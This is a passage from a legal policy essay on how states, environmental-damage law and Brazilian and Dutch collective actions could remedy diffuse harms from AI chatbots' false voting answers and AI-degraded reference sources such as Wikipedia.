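The judge can impose less than the maximum, so a high count need not produce a huge penalty. Counting 300,000 readers at $20 each would produce the same $6 million penalty as counting 2,400 false answers at the full rate. California's judges consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. When the state sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations and charged $1,250 for each, half the maximum. In 2022 an appeals court cut the total from $344 million to $302 million because there was no evidence of what sales staff had said to doctors. An AI company would have trouble arguing that such evidence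 is missing, since it usually has a record of the conversations.

The formula works badly when the harm is ambient, coming from a general decline rather than separate events. In the flooded-source case, the company has made no statement to Wikipedia's readers, so a court has no obvious unit to count. A legislature could define one, such as each day a company fails to correct a known fault, but judges can't easily invent one. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports a broader complaint from Torrez, whose office won the $375 million penalty against Meta. He said that New Mexico's consumer protection act had not changed since 1970 and did not anticipate companies of this size.

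### Claims about a product and its effect on public debate

Deception law covers what sellers say about what they sell. If a company calls its AI assistant accurate, a court can compare that claim with test results, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. In 2024, for example, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patient records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures.

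An assistant's wrong answers are not advertising, although some statutes are broad enough for a state to argue that the answers are themselves the product. That argument faces First Amendment objections. Deception law also protects people as customers, so it does not cover a citizen who never uses the assistant, even if she has to live with the result of an election that its errors affected.

The remedy has the same limit, because a company can comply by deleting the word "reliable" from its web page and telling users to check with election officials, while the assistant goes on making the same mistakes. Those changes would help careful users, and competition might then push companies to improve, but a suit about advertising could also succeed without leaving the public better informed about the election.

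### Attorneys general and speech they dislike

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general use the position to run for higher office. Giving them power over the accuracy of AI answers could therefore give them power over political speech. In July 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last.

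In the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey argued that chatbots' rankings of presidents on antisemitism could be consumer fraud because the companies advertised the chatbots as neutral. He cited Missouri's consumer protection statute and demanded all internal records on how the companies select, curate or censor inputs. His theory turned a dispute about opinion into one about advertising, since no court can establish the correct ranking. A year earlier, Missouri had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, objecting to federal pressure on social media companies.

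Courts can stop at least some attempts by officials to use their enforcement powers to influence speech. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, University of Chicago law professor Genevieve Lakier says that the power to enforce consumer law does not allow an official to pressure companies into changing their products' output about Trump. She was applying *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. In May 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had criticised X.

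Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't matter if companies prefer to appease politicians. An investigation requires little from an attorney general, and it may turn up embarrassing emails even if he never sues. The objection is more serious in this form because a court has nothing to review when a company quietly changes its chatbot's answers.

The best safeguard is probably to limit what these suits can cover. A statute could let attorneys general act only on false statements about voting procedure that can be checked against an official source, and only after the company has had notice and a chance to correct them. Bailey could not have used such a law to complain about a ranking of presidents. It also helps when attorneys general of both parties act together. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition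 Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter from 36 attorneys general of both parties opposing a federal move to override state AI laws. A coalition like that might well agree that a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline, but would be unlikely to agree on which president it should praise.

### Where the money goes

Money that a state wins on behalf of the public might not be spent on repairing the harm. The best-known example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued mainly over the cost of treating sick smokers, but the agreement let legislatures spend the money as they liked. The federal Government Accountability Office found that, of about $53 billion received in fiscal years 2000 to 2005, the states allotted about 30 percent to health care, 23 percent to filling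 budget gaps and less than 4 percent to tobacco control. A state could likewise spend a penalty over false voting information on something unrelated, such as roads.

Later settlements have been stricter. The $26 billion agreement that three opioid distributors and Johnson & Johnson reached with state and local governments in 2021 requires the governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on addressing the epidemic. The judge in New Mexico went further and divided Meta's nuisance payment among specific purposes. A settlement over voting information could send the money to county election offices for corrections and helplines. Civil penalties are harder to direct because statutes often send them to the state's general budget.

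A payment can also deter a company no matter where the money goes. Cigarette makers raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after the settlement. Smoking among high school students fell from about 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, though higher taxes and public campaigns also contributed.

The tobacco settlement required the companies to pay the states and to put internal documents online. They also had to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking kills. An attorney general could similarly ask an AI company to publish its tests of how its assistant answers voting questions. A company that agreed to this would give up the First Amendment objection it could raise against a statute requiring the same disclosure. But a company under political pressure could also agree to change what its chatbot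 tells people about presidents, so a judge would need to examine the terms before approving them.

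## Environmental damage law as a model

An oil spill can kill thousands of wild birds, and no owner can sue for them because nobody owned them. Under federal statutes dating from the 1970s, American public officials claim the cost of repairing such damage from the polluter and spend the money on the repair. State suits often leave open how much a defendant owes for damage to a shared good and where the payment goes, and these statutes address both questions. But legislators designed them for things that scientists can measure, such as birds and acres of marsh, so the rules are harder to apply to public knowledge.

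### Natural resource damages

The two main statutes are the Superfund law of 1980, which covers hazardous substances, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Under both, a polluter owes natural resource damages on top of the cost of the clean-up, and the government doesn't have to prove carelessness. The Superfund provisions in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* allow few defences. A polluter can avoid liability by proving that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or an unrelated third party. If it blames a third party, it must also show that it took due care.

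Suppose a tanker spills oil over a 100-acre coastal marsh. The first step is to identify the trustees, the officials who claim damages on the public's behalf. The President, the state's governor and Indian tribes each designate trustees. Under the Oil Pollution Act's rules in the U.S. Code's *Natural resources*, the resource must be one "belonging to, managed by, controlled by, or appertaining to" a government. Courts have read such wording broadly. The Federalist Society's *Natural Resource Damages* notes that trustees have recovered damages for polluted groundwater beneath private land.

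The trustees then need a baseline. eCFR's *Definitions*, from the federal rules on oil spills, defines it as the condition that would have existed without the incident, which can differ from the condition before it. If a drought would have killed ten acres of the marsh anyway, the baseline is 90 acres. Trustees can estimate it from old records, from similar places that the oil didn't reach, or by counting losses directly, such as dead animals. Companies often contest these estimates. An industry presentation, *Lessons Learned Regulatory Requirements to Consider Baseline in NRDA Industry Experience* (2022), lists natural variation, earlier damage and other contributors among the recurring disputes.

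The trustees then assess the injury. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a trustee for coasts and oceans, starts by collecting evidence that will soon disappear. NOAA's *Evaluate Environmental Harm* describes the ecological studies that follow and the economic studies of lost fishing and swimming. The trustees must trace a path from the spill to the damage. If their assessment follows the federal rules, a court presumes it is right unless the company proves otherwise.

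The restoration plan has two parts. Primary restoration returns the marsh to its baseline, and trustees may let it recover naturally. Compensatory restoration makes up for what the public loses in the meantime. Ignoring the drought, if all 100 acres are useless for five years, the public loses 500 acre-years of marsh. The trustees could replace them by creating 25 acres of new marsh that lasts for 20 years. Real calculations also allow for partial recovery and give less weight to later years. Trustees must publish the plan and consider the public's comments.

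The company responsible for the damage pays for the restoration, for the resource's lost value until it recovers, and for the damage assessment. Trustees must keep the money in a separate account and spend it only on the restoration plan. Under the Oil Pollution Act, anyone can sue if a federal trustee neglects a mandatory duty.

An early Superfund regulation would have made these rules much weaker by limiting damages to the cost of restoration or the value of the lost uses, whichever was less. A federal appeals court struck it down in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), using the example of a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. The regulation would have limited damages to the market value of the seals' pelts, about $15 each, even if restoring the colony cost much more. Under such a rule, damages for harm to a free encyclopedia would be even lower, because its readers pay nothing.

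### The Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon settlements

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In a 1991 settlement with the federal and state governments, Exxon agreed to pay $900 million over ten years for damage to natural resources. It also paid $100 million in restitution and a $25 million fine in the criminal case. The government trustees used much of the civil payment to protect more than 600,000 acres of habitat.

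The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and its well leaked for 87 days. In a 2016 settlement, BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for natural resource damages, including $1 billion it had already promised for early restoration and up to $700 million for damage not yet discovered. It also agreed to a $5.5 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* notes that the Oil Pollution Act capped economic damages from an offshore rig at $75 million, but the cap doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules.

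The reserve for undiscovered damage would be a useful precedent for claims about information, since errors in a reference source can also be discovered years later. But both spills had an obvious cause, and the responsible companies were easy to identify.

### Contingent valuation

Most Americans will never visit Prince William Sound, but many value its survival. Economists call this passive-use value, and the federal rules on oil spills include it in a resource's value. It has no market price, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay for a public good.

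Alaska commissioned the best-known survey of this kind from Richard Carson and colleagues, who interviewed about 1,000 people in their homes in 1991. The interviewers described the spill and then a plan to prevent another like it, under which Coast Guard ships would escort tankers through the sound for ten years. Each household would pay for the plan through a one-time tax. Interviewers quoted an amount between $10 and $120 and asked how the person would vote. About two-thirds said yes at $10 and about a third at $120, and the median household was willing to pay about $31. The total was therefore:

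$31 × 90.8 million households ≈ $2.8 billion

The median is the highest tax that would win a majority vote. The average would have been much higher because some households were willing to pay far more than the rest, so the researchers' choice of the median was cautious. Exxon settled the civil case before trial for about a third of the estimate, so no court tested the figure.

Exxon paid for research that attacked the method. In one experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save different numbers of migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In an influential 1994 article, the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that such answers express support for a good cause rather than measure what people would give up for a particular result. Critics also note that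 respondents don't have to pay, and experiments often find that people promise more than they hand over.

Michael Hanemann, an economist who had worked on the Alaska survey, replied that the bird experiment was a poor test. The researchers had stopped people in shopping malls and told different groups that the deaths amounted to much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent or about 2 percent of the birds, which many people would reasonably treat as much the same. Better surveys often find that people offer to pay more for more protection. In 1993, a panel that NOAA convened under the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that a careful survey can give a court a reliable starting point. It recommended face-to-face interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated tax, and a check that answers change with the size of the harm. Hausman still called the method "hopeless" in 2012. Defenders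 answer that leaving out passive-use value amounts to valuing it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

Someone could run the same survey about a damaged encyclopedia. If the median household in a state of three million households would pay $4 to make it reliable again, the harm comes to $12 million. But people who trust an unreliable source don't know what they have lost. The interviewer would have to tell them how many errors AI had added, and the company would contest that number, whereas nobody seriously disputed the damage that interviewers described in the Alaska survey. Calculating the cost of repair avoids this problem, and since 1996 the federal rules have mostly steered trustees towards that approach.

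### Ecological damage in French law

Under France's ordinary civil law, local governments and conservation groups can sue over environmental harm. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, polluting about 400 kilometres of coast. Local governments and conservation groups joined the criminal case against the oil company Total and others. In September 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld damages of about €200 million. Roughly €13 million was for harm to the environment itself, separate from lost income or clean-up costs.

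Parliament wrote the principle into the Civil Code in 2016 (now articles 1246 to 1252). Whoever is responsible for ecological damage must repair it. The code defines this damage as non-negligible harm to the elements or functions of ecosystems, or to the collective benefits people draw from the environment. The state, affected local authorities and environmental associations at least five years old can all sue. The judge must order repair in kind where possible. Otherwise the defendant pays damages, which the claimant must spend on the environment. Judges can also order measures to prevent or stop damage.

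The phrase "collective benefits" comes close to describing a collective good, and a legislature could use a similar definition for a reference source that everyone reads. French law also allows several kinds of claimant, so repair doesn't depend on one government office. However, several claimants may seek payment for the same harm, and the code has no detailed procedure like the American one for calculating the payment.

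A later French case shows how a court can set a baseline for a harm with millions of contributors. Four associations sued the state over climate change, and in 2021 the Paris administrative court held it responsible for ecological damage. The government had exceeded the limits it had adopted on national emissions, so the court counted only the excess, without estimating what the climate would have been like under better policies. It put the excess at 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and ordered the government to make up for it by the end of 2022. If a legislature set a maximum error rate for chatbots' answers about voting, a court could likewise measure the excess over that rate without having to reconstruct what voters would otherwise have known.

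### Citizen suits and the Treasury

Several American environmental statutes let citizens sue to enforce them. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice and can then ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties. The penalties go to the US Treasury.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) is the leading case. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, and between 1987 and 1995 it exceeded its permit's limit on mercury discharges into the North Tyger River 489 times. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 although he found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the environmental groups had standing because their members lived nearby and had stopped swimming or fishing there out of reasonable concern about the pollution. The Court reasoned that the penalty,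 though paid to the government, helped the members by discouraging further violations. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that private groups were doing the government's job of enforcing the law.

The groups didn't have to prove damage to the river, only that Laidlaw had exceeded its permit and that this had affected how their members used the river. If a statute set a maximum error rate for voting information and an AI assistant exceeded it, a voter who had relied on the assistant and reasonably stopped using it would have an argument like the one in *Laidlaw*. She would probably also have to persuade the court, under *TransUnion*, that her loss resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised, and courts are less familiar with injuries from unreliable chatbots than from polluted rivers.

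This route would do little in the fake-call case, because the Court has held that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are entirely in the past. It also wouldn't pay for repairs. The penalty in Laidlaw was meant to deter violations, and none of it had to be spent on the North Tyger River.

### The public trust doctrine

The idea of a government holding nature in trust is older than Superfund. In 1869 Illinois gave a railway company more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront, and four years later it repealed the grant. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), holding that the state owned the lake bed in trust for people who used the water for travel, trade and fishing, and could not give away control of the whole harbour.

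The law professor Joseph Sax revived the public trust doctrine in 1970 as a way for citizens to challenge officials who neglected public resources. California's Supreme Court applied it in 1983 to Mono Lake, which was shrinking because Los Angeles took water from the streams that fed it. The court held that the state must consider the public trust when it allocates water and can reconsider old allocations. The doctrine varies by state, and most courts still confine it to water, shorelines and sometimes wildlife.

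Unlike a Superfund claim, the public trust doctrine mainly restrains the government. If applied to information, it would fit official records best. A state that gave one AI company exclusive use of its register of polling places would be doing something like what Illinois did when it granted a railroad the land under Chicago's harbour. No court appears to have extended the doctrine that far, and freedom of information laws already provide some of the same protection. The doctrine would offer little help against a company that damaged a private encyclopedia.

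### Suncor v. Boulder County

False information crosses state lines as easily as air pollution. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a case about whether states may apply their own tort law to a harm that isn't confined by borders.

In 2018, Boulder County, the City of Boulder and San Miguel County sued the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil in Colorado over the local costs of climate change and what the plaintiffs call decades of misinformation. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority*, the claims include public nuisance, private nuisance, trespass and conspiracy. Colorado's Supreme Court let the claims proceed by five votes to two in May 2025. The Climate Litigation Database records that the dissenters thought the Clean Air Act did not authorise the interstate part of the claims, and that the federal government's control of foreign affairs ruled out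 the international part.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) presents two questions. The first is whether federal law rules out state claims for injuries caused by the effects of worldwide greenhouse gas emissions. The second, which the justices added themselves, is whether they have jurisdiction yet, since Colorado's courts haven't reached a final judgment.

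The companies argued that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act both bar the suit. Their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, warned that a win for Boulder would let about 90,000 municipalities make energy policy by asking juries for damages, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh was the most sympathetic to the companies and cited a "wall of precedent" that treats interstate air and water pollution as a federal matter.

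Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case concerns deception by companies that sell fossil fuels, not emissions. He compared it to cases where a New Yorker defames a Boulder resident on national television or a Californian releases a computer virus that does damage in Colorado, and argued that no one has thought only federal law could provide a remedy in either. Justice Kagan compared the suit to the tobacco and opioid cases and asked why federal law hadn't blocked those too. Shanmugam answered that those cases involved more specific harms and no air or water pollution, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026).

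Chief Justice Roberts pressed both sides. He noted that courts allow suits against someone who throws a rock over a state border and hits a person on the other side, but predicted that if Boulder won, a municipality in every state would copy its complaint the next day. The Environmental Protection Agency disclaimed authority over greenhouse gases this year, and Justice Gorsuch wondered whether that left a harm over which "nobody can sue at all".

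Observers disagreed about which way the Court was leaning. Roll Call thought that a majority looked doubtful about Boulder's suit, while *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) quoted a law professor who said the companies' broadest theory "had a bad day". Justice Samuel Alito didn't take part, so a tie is possible. Either a tie or a ruling that the Court lacks jurisdiction would let the case continue in Colorado. The case still appears to be undecided, and Roll Call expected a decision by the end of June 2027.

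For lawsuits over AI, the grounds of the decision matter more than who wins. A ruling that relied on the Clean Air Act would have little effect on a suit over a chatbot, because no comparable federal statute regulates the accuracy of chatbots' answers. A ruling that the Constitution prevents states from penalising conduct elsewhere would be much more serious for such suits, since AI companies run the same models for the whole country. Even then, Colorado could argue that a chatbot giving the wrong deadline for registering to vote there mainly harms Colorado, but no state could make the same argument about damage to Wikipedia.

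### Data pollution

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the fullest case for treating information harms like environmental ones in *Data Pollution* (2019). He argued that privacy law addresses harm to the people who hand over data but neglects the harm to everyone else. For example, the fitness company Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes that revealed the location of military bases. The users had shared their routes willingly, and most of the damage was to national security. He described the use of Facebook data to manipulate voters in similar terms.

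In his view, contracts, tort suits and privacy notices fail against data pollution much as they failed against factory smoke, because the activity mostly harms people who did not agree to it. He proposed adapting three tools from environmental law: limits on the data companies collect, a tax on data, and liability for data spills.

Comparisons of this kind have critics. Lauren Scholz argued in *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* (2019) that the popular analogy between data and oil is misleading and that courts should be careful with it. Salomé Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), also starts from the effects of data on people other than the one who supplied it. But she proposes democratic control over which data companies collect and for what purposes, which a tax or damages award would not provide.

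The analogy is weaker still for false AI-generated text, because the harm varies widely between items. A tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government can tax it by weight. A false sentence about a deadline may mislead thousands of voters or go unread. A tax on all chatbot answers would also fall mostly on harmless ones, since 12 percent of answers in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test were false or outdated. A tax on false answers alone would require officials to decide which answers are false, and the taxed company would have a strong First Amendment objection.

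Liability, Ben-Shahar's third tool, is therefore the most promising for errors that someone can identify and repair. Liability still requires the elements of a natural resource claim, starting with a trustee.

### Who would be trustee of public knowledge

Even if courts treated sources of information as resources, existing law would cover only the few that belong to a government, such as a state's election website and its register of polling places. It would not cover Wikipedia or the AI assistants that private companies run. A legislature could write a wider rule, as France did for ecosystems that nobody owns.

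Choosing a trustee would still be awkward. In many states the obvious candidate for voting information is the secretary of state, who is usually an elected politician. Brian Kemp was Georgia's secretary of state in 2018 while he was running for governor, so as trustee he would have been assessing the accuracy of information about his own election. A public library, a university or an association like those that sue in France would be more independent of the government, but it would have less democratic authority, and somebody would have to choose it.

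### What the baseline would be

The baseline is easier to find for a text than for the public's beliefs. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, which is a better record than scientists have for most rivers. In the flooded-source case, researchers could compare the error rate in a sample of articles from before 2022 with today's rate. As a control, they could use articles that only experienced editors may change. They could also count false sentences one by one, as trustees count dead birds.

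They would still have to separate AI's effect from that of vandals, older automated text and a shortage of volunteers. The federal oil-spill rules also require an incident, defined as one or more events "having the same origin". The actions of thousands of unrelated users hardly qualify, unless a court treats the model they all used as the origin. Environmental law has not solved this problem for pollution either. Under the U.S. Code, Superfund's trust fund can't pay natural resource claims over long-term exposure to air pollutants from "multiple or diffuse sources".

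The wrong-answers case fits better because one assistant made all the errors, and the baseline could be its accuracy after the company fixes the fault. Trustees could assess the damage to the assistant as a source of information, but probably not to the electorate, because nobody has a record of voters' beliefs like the one Wikipedia has of its content.

### What restoration would mean

In the earlier example, the primary restoration would be correcting the encyclopedia's errors, which editors could do for $2 million. Suppose the errors made 10,000 articles unreliable for two years. Readers would have lost 20,000 article-years of reliable information, and the trustee could replace them by paying for expert checks on 2,000 other articles every year for ten years. At $50 a check, that comes to $1 million. If the assessment cost $100,000, the company would owe $3.1 million.

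A polluter can argue that a marsh will recover naturally at no cost, and an AI company could make the same argument about Wikipedia, because volunteers correct errors every day. But those corrections are unpaid work, and a sensible rule would charge the company for it.

Elections allow much less restoration. After polling day, a trustee could do little more than pay for better voter information at the next election.

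### Why a government trustee for truth is more dangerous

A trustee for a river measures things like oil in sediment, and the results don't depend on the chemist's politics, but a trustee for public knowledge would have to decide which account of the facts is accurate before measuring any departure from it. If courts also had to presume that the trustee's assessment was correct, as they do for oil spills, a company would have to disprove the government's version of the facts.

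Governments also have a stake in what people believe about them, and they can damage public knowledge themselves. In January 2025, US health agencies took down web pages and data to comply with a presidential order on gender, and the next month a federal judge ordered them to restore many of the pages. Under the American model, the government that removed the pages could also be the trustee.

Mistakes by a trustee with power over information would also be harder to correct. If a river trustee wastes money or ignores a polluter, journalists can report it and voters can react. An information trustee could put pressure on the sources that would expose its mistakes. It could do this without censoring anyone, by threatening an expensive assessment or by giving its restoration money only to fact-checkers who agree with the government.

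Some public role is still possible despite this objection. Governments already run libraries, schools and statistical offices, and courts decide questions of fact every day. The danger depends mostly on the trustee's powers. A trustee that could only pay for additions and corrections, not remove anything, would be much safer than one that could order companies to change their AI systems' answers. As with suits by attorneys general, a legislature could limit the trustee's claims to facts that an official source can settle. It could also drop the presumption in the trustee's favour, but it should keep the Oil Pollution Act's rules on public comment and lawsuits against negligent trustees.

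Independent leadership would help, but it can lead to deadlock. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three, so its members have often split evenly and done nothing. A trustee with the same structure would leave some errors unrepaired when its members disagreed. That is acceptable for disputed political claims, and members should rarely disagree about facts such as the date of an election.

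## Collective actions for diffuse interests in Brazil and Europe

In Brazil, an interest that everyone shares can be the basis of a claim, whereas a US federal judge can dismiss a claim for that reason. Law 7,347 of 1985 introduced the public civil action, which lets prosecutors, government bodies and associations sue over damage to a diffuse interest, meaning an indivisible interest that belongs to an indeterminate group. France has a similar rule, but only for ecological damage. Dutch foundations can also sue on the public's behalf, and one won a court order against Meta weeks before a national election. European Union law is narrower, because its directives on collective claims and defective products protect consumers and injured people.

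### Diffuse rights in Brazil

Brazil's Consumer Code of 1990 defines a diffuse right as an indivisible right held by an indeterminate number of people connected only by circumstance. Everyone who might see a misleading television advertisement has such a right, whether or not they buy the product. A collective right is also indivisible but belongs to a definite group, such as the pupils of a school that raises its fees unlawfully. The Code also lets courts hear together separate claims with a common origin, such as those of people who bought the same faulty car. An American class action could help the car buyers but not the television viewers.

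Public prosecutors bring many of these suits. Public defenders, the federal, state and local governments, and associations at least a year old can also sue, if the interest falls within the association's purposes. None of them needs to have been harmed. An association that loses does not pay the other side's lawyers unless it sued in bad faith, so a small group can afford to defend an interest that is worth little to any one person. If a suit fails for lack of evidence, someone else can sue with better evidence. If it succeeds, individual victims can rely on the judgment when they claim their own losses.

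The usual monetary remedy is collective moral damages. In Brazilian law, moral damages compensate for harm that is not financial, such as distress or an insult to someone's dignity, and courts also award them for harm to society as a whole. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court on federal statutes, does not require proof that anyone suffered, but the violation must be serious enough to offend the community's basic values.

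Damages go to a public fund instead of to the claimant. Brazil's 1985 law reserves the money for restoring damaged goods and puts the fund under a council that includes prosecutors and community representatives. The federal Fund for the Defence of Diffuse Rights pays for projects in areas such as the environment, consumer protection and cultural heritage, so damages awarded over false information need not be spent on repairing that kind of harm. In some years the government has also left most of the fund's income unspent.

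### The Jovem Pan judgment

In November 2025, Judge Denise Avelar ordered the radio network Jovem Pan to pay R$1.58 million (then about $300,000) for damage to Brazilian society. Her judgment for the 6ª Vara Cível Federal de São Paulo (2025), a federal trial court, covers broadcasts from January 2022 to January 9, 2023, the day after rioters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. Prosecutors alleged that the network's commentators had repeatedly and baselessly undermined trust in the election, urged people to disobey court rulings and encouraged the armed forces to intervene.

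Jovem Pan answered that the commentators spoke for themselves, that many other outlets had discussed doubts about the voting machines, and that it had broadcast editorials defending the electoral system. Avelar found that the commentators were part of a format the network had designed, in which a presenter introduced the day's events and handed over to them. In her view, brief disclaimers could not undo hours of such programming. She noted that the network had removed many videos from YouTube after learning of the prosecutors' inquiry, and that Google had to supply copies to the court.

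Avelar applied a free speech test. Brazil's Supreme Court has held that a news company is liable for an interviewee's false accusation of a crime only if it knew the accusation was false or was grossly negligent in checking it. Avelar thought systematic disinformation was worse than one guest's remark, and she found that Jovem Pan had known the statements were false. The test resembles the American actual malice rule, but an American court would apply that rule to a claim by someone the broadcasts had defamed, and the claimant here was the public.

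The judge awarded only money. Prosecutors had also asked for the network to lose its three broadcasting licences and to air accurate information as a collective right of reply. The right of reply would have come much closer to repairing the harm, and Brazilian courts sometimes grant one. In 2018, the federal appeals court for São Paulo upheld a collective right of reply for Afro-Brazilian religions that television programmes had insulted.

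### Google and the AI-generated doctors

On December 2, 2026, a São Paulo state judge ordered Google to pay R$2 million over YouTube channels on which AI-generated avatars posed as doctors. The avatars wore white coats, claimed decades of practice and sold guides and "natural" remedies, mainly to older people, according to *Justiça condena Google a pagar R$ 2 mi*, a Folhapress report in Bahia Notícias. Some videos told viewers to replace their medicines with miracle recipes.

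A health ministry programme had found 97 profiles of fake doctors made with AI. On September 4, the government's lawyers gave YouTube 72 hours to remove the content or make clear that the characters were artificial. Their list had 118 web addresses, 10 of them on other platforms. YouTube took down 94 and left 14 up, saying that nobody had shown them to be unlawful. Two associations then sued Google for R$100 million. DOL's *Google é processado em R$ 100 milhões por falsos médicos de IA* (2026) reported the suit on September 24. The judge ruled ten weeks later.

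She relied on a Supreme Court interpretation of Brazil's internet law under which a platform is liable for other people's unlawful content if it does not remove the content within a reasonable time after being notified. In the United States, Section 230 would probably have defeated the claim. Google must keep all 108 YouTube addresses offline and suspend copies that reuse the banned characters once someone sends it their addresses. The fine for disobeying is R$5,000 a day, up to R$500,000 for each obligation.

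The judge refused several broader requests, including warnings to people who had watched the videos, reports every six months, and a rule that people presenting themselves as doctors must prove they are registered before earning money from videos. The associations plan to appeal to obtain these measures and the full R$100 million. Google, which can also appeal, had argued that suspending whole channels and monitoring content would be prior censorship.

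The case had potential individual victims. An 85-year-old wrote in a comment that he had replaced his stomach medicine with sweet potato. The associations did not have to find him or prove that he had fallen ill, which is the main advantage of a diffuse claim. But the defendant was the host of the videos, not the company whose AI tool produced them. In the flooded-source case, the same reasoning would make the Wikimedia Foundation liable for text it failed to remove after a notice, while the AI developers would pay nothing.

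### Awards without a measure

Avelar acknowledged in the Jovem Pan judgment that no fixed criteria exist for quantifying collective damage. Recent awards by trial courts are hard to reconcile:

| Conduct | Defendant | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation over about a year | Jovem Pan | R$1.58 million |
| AI-generated doctors on YouTube | Google | R$2 million |
| False health information during the pandemic | Google | R$5 million |
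| Promotion of an unproven "Covid kit" of medicines | A doctors' association and three companies | R$55 million |

A court in the state of Maranhão made the R$5 million award but refused to make Google set up mechanisms that the court regarded as prior censorship, according to *Google é condenado a pagar R$ 5 milhões* (Bezerra, 2026). The largest sum combines R$45 million and R$10 million from two suits, according to Cleber Toledo's *Defensores do tratamento precoce contra Covid-19 são condenados*. The companies in those suits included the drug maker Vitamedic.

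The prosecutors had asked for R$13.4 million, a tenth of Jovem Pan's declared assets. Avelar awarded about 1.5 percent of the network's net worth, based on the national reach of the broadcasts, their timing and their potential for harm. None of these factors measures how many listeners believed what they heard. The same percentage of the net assets that Google's parent company reported for 2024, about $325 billion, would be nearly $4.9 billion. The judge in the doctors case, by contrast, called R$100 million excessive because Google had already removed part of the content.

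Supporters can reply that the awards are meant partly to deter, and that American civil penalties deter without an exact measure of the harm. But statutes usually cap those penalties for each violation, which makes them easier to predict. A publisher that cannot predict what a mistake will cost may avoid difficult subjects. Repair costs would be a better starting point for awards, as they are in American claims for damaged natural resources. In the doctors case, for example, a court could have started with the cost of a campaign to reach the people who had watched the videos.

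The choice of claimant also affects how political a case may be. Brazil's prosecutors are career officials whom the constitution protects from government instructions, which makes them less political than elected American attorneys general. But governments can sue too. President Lula's government joined the prosecutors' case against Jovem Pan, whose commentators had often favoured his defeated rival, Jair Bolsonaro. According to Brasil de Fato, the government also sought R$500,000 and a corrective notice from the media company Brasil Paralelo over a video questioning the case of Maria da Penha, after whom Brazil named its law on domestic violence.

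Other government claims involve less political speech. In a 2025 suit against Meta over fraudulent advertisements with manipulated images, the federal government (União) argued that the advertisements had damaged the financial system as a whole, which it described as a diffuse value. A prosecutor could make the same argument about public trust in an election, although Brazil's electoral court handles much campaign disinformation. *MPF e TSE apertam o cerco contra desinformação por inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026) reports a study that found the main AI platforms were breaking the country's election rules.

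### Public-interest claims in the Netherlands

Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code allows a foundation or association to sue to protect similar interests of other people if its articles of association commit it to those interests. Since 2020 such organisations have been able to claim damages for a group, under strict rules on funding and governance. The rules are lighter for an organisation with an idealistic aim that asks only for a court order, but it must still represent the people concerned and first try to settle with the defendant.

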